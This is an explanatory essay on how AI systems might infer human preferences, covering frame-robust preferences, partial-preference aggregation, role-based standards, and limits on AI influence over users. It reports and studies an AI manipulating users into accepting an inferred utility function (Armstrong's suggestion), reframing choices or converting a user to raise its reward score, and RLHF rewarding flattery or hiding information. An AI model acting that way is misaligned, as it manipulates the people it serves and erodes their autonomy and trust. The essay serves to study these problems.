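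In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised what they called preference purification, the practice of looking for consistent preferences beneath people's errors. They argued that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Luke Muehlhauser's hope of finding a hidden utility function in one of the brain's systems is a version of this idea.

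Infante and his co-authors consider a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, the customer might find cake more tempting when it is at the front, and no rule of reasoning determines how much anyone should want cake. Removing every error could therefore leave the customer with preferences that still depend on the display.

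An AI would still have many factual mistakes to correct. If Alice orders a salad because she thinks it has fewer calories than a burger, but the dressing gives it more, the assistant can tell her so without a theory of her inner self. The objection matters when a person would give two different answers even with all the facts.

### Keeping what every frame supports

Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is the mistake. It keeps a preference only if the person's choices support it in every frame. Suppose a student has three programmes to choose from in the disease problem. A saves 200 people for certain, B is the gamble that may save all 600, and C saves 100 for certain. With invented answers, the result might look like this:

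| Pair | Wording about survivors | Wording about deaths | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B | B over A | Nothing |
| A and C | A over C | A over C | A over C |
| B and C | B over C | B over C | B over C |

The student ranks the programmes A, B, C under one wording and B, A, C under the other. An AI could reject C on the student's behalf without deciding which wording is more misleading.

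The preferences that remain cannot form a cycle. An option ranks below another only if the person never picks it when the other is available, so if A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the person couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one option that no other option on it ranks above.

This helps even with Maurice, whose preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are circular. Suppose he picks Rome when all three are available. Home no longer ranks above Rome, because he chose Rome when he could have stayed home. Rome still ranks above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home, so Rome is the only option with nothing ranked above it.

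The method's weakness is that one odd frame can erase a preference that every other frame supports. If a third wording led the student to rank C first, the AI would have no guidance even on whether to save 200 people or 100. As psychologists discovered more framing effects, the AI would have less to act on. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made under a misunderstanding, and they suggested using evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify those choices. This recovers some of the ranking, but someone must again decide which choices were mistakes. When Alice's two requests conflict, the method gives no ranking, but the assistant must still decide whether to order the food.

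### Building one function from many small preferences

Stuart Armstrong wants a complete utility function rather than only the part that every frame supports. His research agenda starts from what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons that people make in their own minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption. But because they concern what happens inside the person's head, his own theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour doesn't rule it out. The procedure goes roughly like this:

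1. Find out which partial preferences the person has, and how strong each one is, by asking short hypothetical questions. A long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before.
2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to new situations, giving less weight to judgments about extreme or unfamiliar ones.
3. Collect the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, and use them to raise or lower the weights of the others.
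4. Add up the results to get a single utility function.

Armstrong thinks adding up a person's preferences usually works because they are rarely complete opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games. He wants the AI to have a utility function because he expects the function to remain stable if the AI modifies itself. Including all of a person's preferences should also help prevent disasters, since a strong preference against killing everyone would count against any result that involved it.

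However, the result depends on the rules for combining preferences, even when the person's answers stay the same. Suppose Alice's desire for fast food has a strength of 3 and her desire for good health has a strength of 2. She also wishes her cravings had less influence over her. If the procedure uses this wish to halve the strength of the craving, health wins by 2 to 1.5. If it instead counts the wish as a separate consideration worth 0.5 in favour of health, fast food wins by 3 to 2.5.

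Armstrong admits that his procedure leaves many such choices open and hopes they won't matter much. After working through an example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suspected there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. But it is hard to say what would make one way more accurate than another. As one commenter pointed out, once a developer has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against.

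Another commenter objected that the way a question is asked can affect the answer. Someone with no prior view on tea or coffee might picture a large coffee and a small tea, and pick the coffee. A different wording might have brought a different picture to mind. The utility function would then include preferences that depended on how the procedure asked about them.

Armstrong also expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggested that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would probably rebel more and trust the AI less.

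### Standards that fit the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against looking for a single function that represents everything a person wants. They point out that people who rate AI answers usually respond to a specific question, such as how well an answer follows instructions, so they are judging how good the answer is of its kind. A rater who hates horror films can still recognise a frightening one. These ratings are evidence about what makes a good assistant, but much weaker evidence about what would make the rater's own life go well.

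In their view, an AI should follow standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, avoid pretending to know the best answer to a hard choice, let people change their values without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Such an assistant could remind Alice of her first request and let her decide whether it still applies, without having to work out which request reflects her true utility function.

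Negotiated standards can also protect people whom a majority would outvote. Most users might say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could still have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would prefer this rule once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

But people in related roles can have different standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of AI in healthcare, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Keeping two sets of standards would preserve this difference, which averaging their judgments would hide, but a hospital with one system would still have to decide which set applies when a patient wants to refuse a test. Li also warns that negotiation depends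 on institutions that let people discuss and express their values, so it could worsen existing inequalities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, when people disagree, an AI could follow norms they would agree to if they negotiated, and that people could use separate systems where one person's AI hardly affects anyone else. They also think it is much easier to agree on a few principles than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible for rules against harming other people, but Alice's dinner mainly affects Alice. Under the principles for a good assistant, a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, but the assistant should also respect the person's autonomy. If Alice insists on the burger, these principles conflict, and there is nobody else to negotiate with.

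### When the AI can change the context

An assistant creates some of the contexts it interprets, because it chooses how to describe the options, which to mention first and when to ask. An AI that earned a point whenever someone chose the gamble in the disease problem could raise its score just by describing deaths instead of survivors. Training it to raise its score would favour whichever wording led more people to choose the gamble, even if no one designed it to mislead them.

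An AI can also change people more permanently. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the AI's actions alter the reward function that a person uses to judge it. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who gives every further exposure a score of 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then n exposures in a row earn a total of

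−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him, against his initial wishes.

What the AI does depends on whose judgment counts:

| Whose judgment counts | If Bob starts out uninterested | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Keeps him as he is |
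| Bob's at the end | Converts him | Keeps him as he is |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him as he is, and converts him again if he loses interest |
| Both versions of Bob, who must each find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone, and he loses interest |

Carroll and colleagues argue that, with some simplification, many existing systems resemble one of the first three rows. Recommender systems that learn from clicks count people's reactions at each moment. RLHF is closer to judgment at the end, because raters assess an answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. A developer who fits a reward model once and then trains an AI on it may be relying on judgment at the start. If a therapy chatbot's reward model was fitted to the judgments of a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of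 thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns when the user would otherwise have begun to question them.

Using only the person's starting preferences doesn't even guarantee that the AI won't change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him to write. He would hate being a poet once he became one, but the AI would keep encouraging him because his original self had wanted it.

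Planning less far ahead prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. An AI that considered only Bob's next reaction wouldn't convert him, because he would react so badly to the first exposure. But it would favour clickbait, which attracts users immediately and makes them trust the AI's recommendations less later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

The rule in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may follow a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method, but uses a person's possible selves instead of frames, and it has a similar weakness. Only inaction passes in Bob's case, and Carroll and colleagues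 accept that this will happen in many other settings.

A model of this kind also can't distinguish manipulation from education. Suppose the same numbers described piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Many people would then approve of the AI's persistence, although the mathematics hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

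Giving an AI separate scores for each context, such as work and leisure, can give it a reason to interfere with which context users are in. If the AI adds up its scores over time and finds users easier to please at leisure, it can score higher by keeping them away from work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. They suggest an AI that compares two courses of events only if both go through the same contexts at the same times. Such an AI would try to do well within each context without preferring one context to another, but they thought it unclear how to build this into a system at scale.

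### Setting limits on influence

If an AI that talks to people every day will influence them whatever it does, developers could limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment*. They point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, often for good reasons.

In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changes to people's news feeds affected the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies are evidence that online platforms influence people, but neither tested whether a system had learned to change users' preferences to raise its own score.

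Under this proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Someone who takes on more work to support their family, for example, may end up neglecting it.
- At the end of a set period, the person must not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- The person's preferences must stay close enough to what they would have been under a chosen baseline, such as having no AI or having a human tutor.
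- Factual errors that affect the person's preferences must not grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

Each limit covers cases that the others miss. Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to live on fast food. She has no regrets, so the assistant passes the second test. If it soothed her with false claims, the fourth limit would rule this out. If it told her the truth but gradually led her to stop caring, perhaps only the third limit would stop it.

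That third limit works like a budget. At each moment, the AI measures the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline, and the sum of these distances must not exceed a fixed amount B. There is also a maximum distance at any one moment. As written, the budget limits how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. If an AI tutor raises a pupil's love of music by 1 point on some scale and B is 30, the tutor uses up the budget in 30 days, even if the pupil is delighted with the change.

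Kanwal and Tran consider Carroll and colleagues' rule too cautious, because doing nothing always passes it. Their own proposal permits more, but developers have to choose the baseline and the size of every limit. For example, a tutor that gives a pupil a passion for mathematics has a large influence if the baseline is no tutor, but perhaps none if the baseline is a good human teacher. They acknowledge that these choices are partly normative, and offer the proposal as a sketch for others to develop.

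The wrong baseline can preserve harm. If an AI stays close to what would have happened without it, someone with an addiction may remain addicted. A baseline that includes successful treatment would avoid this, but whoever chooses it has already decided that the craving shouldn't count.
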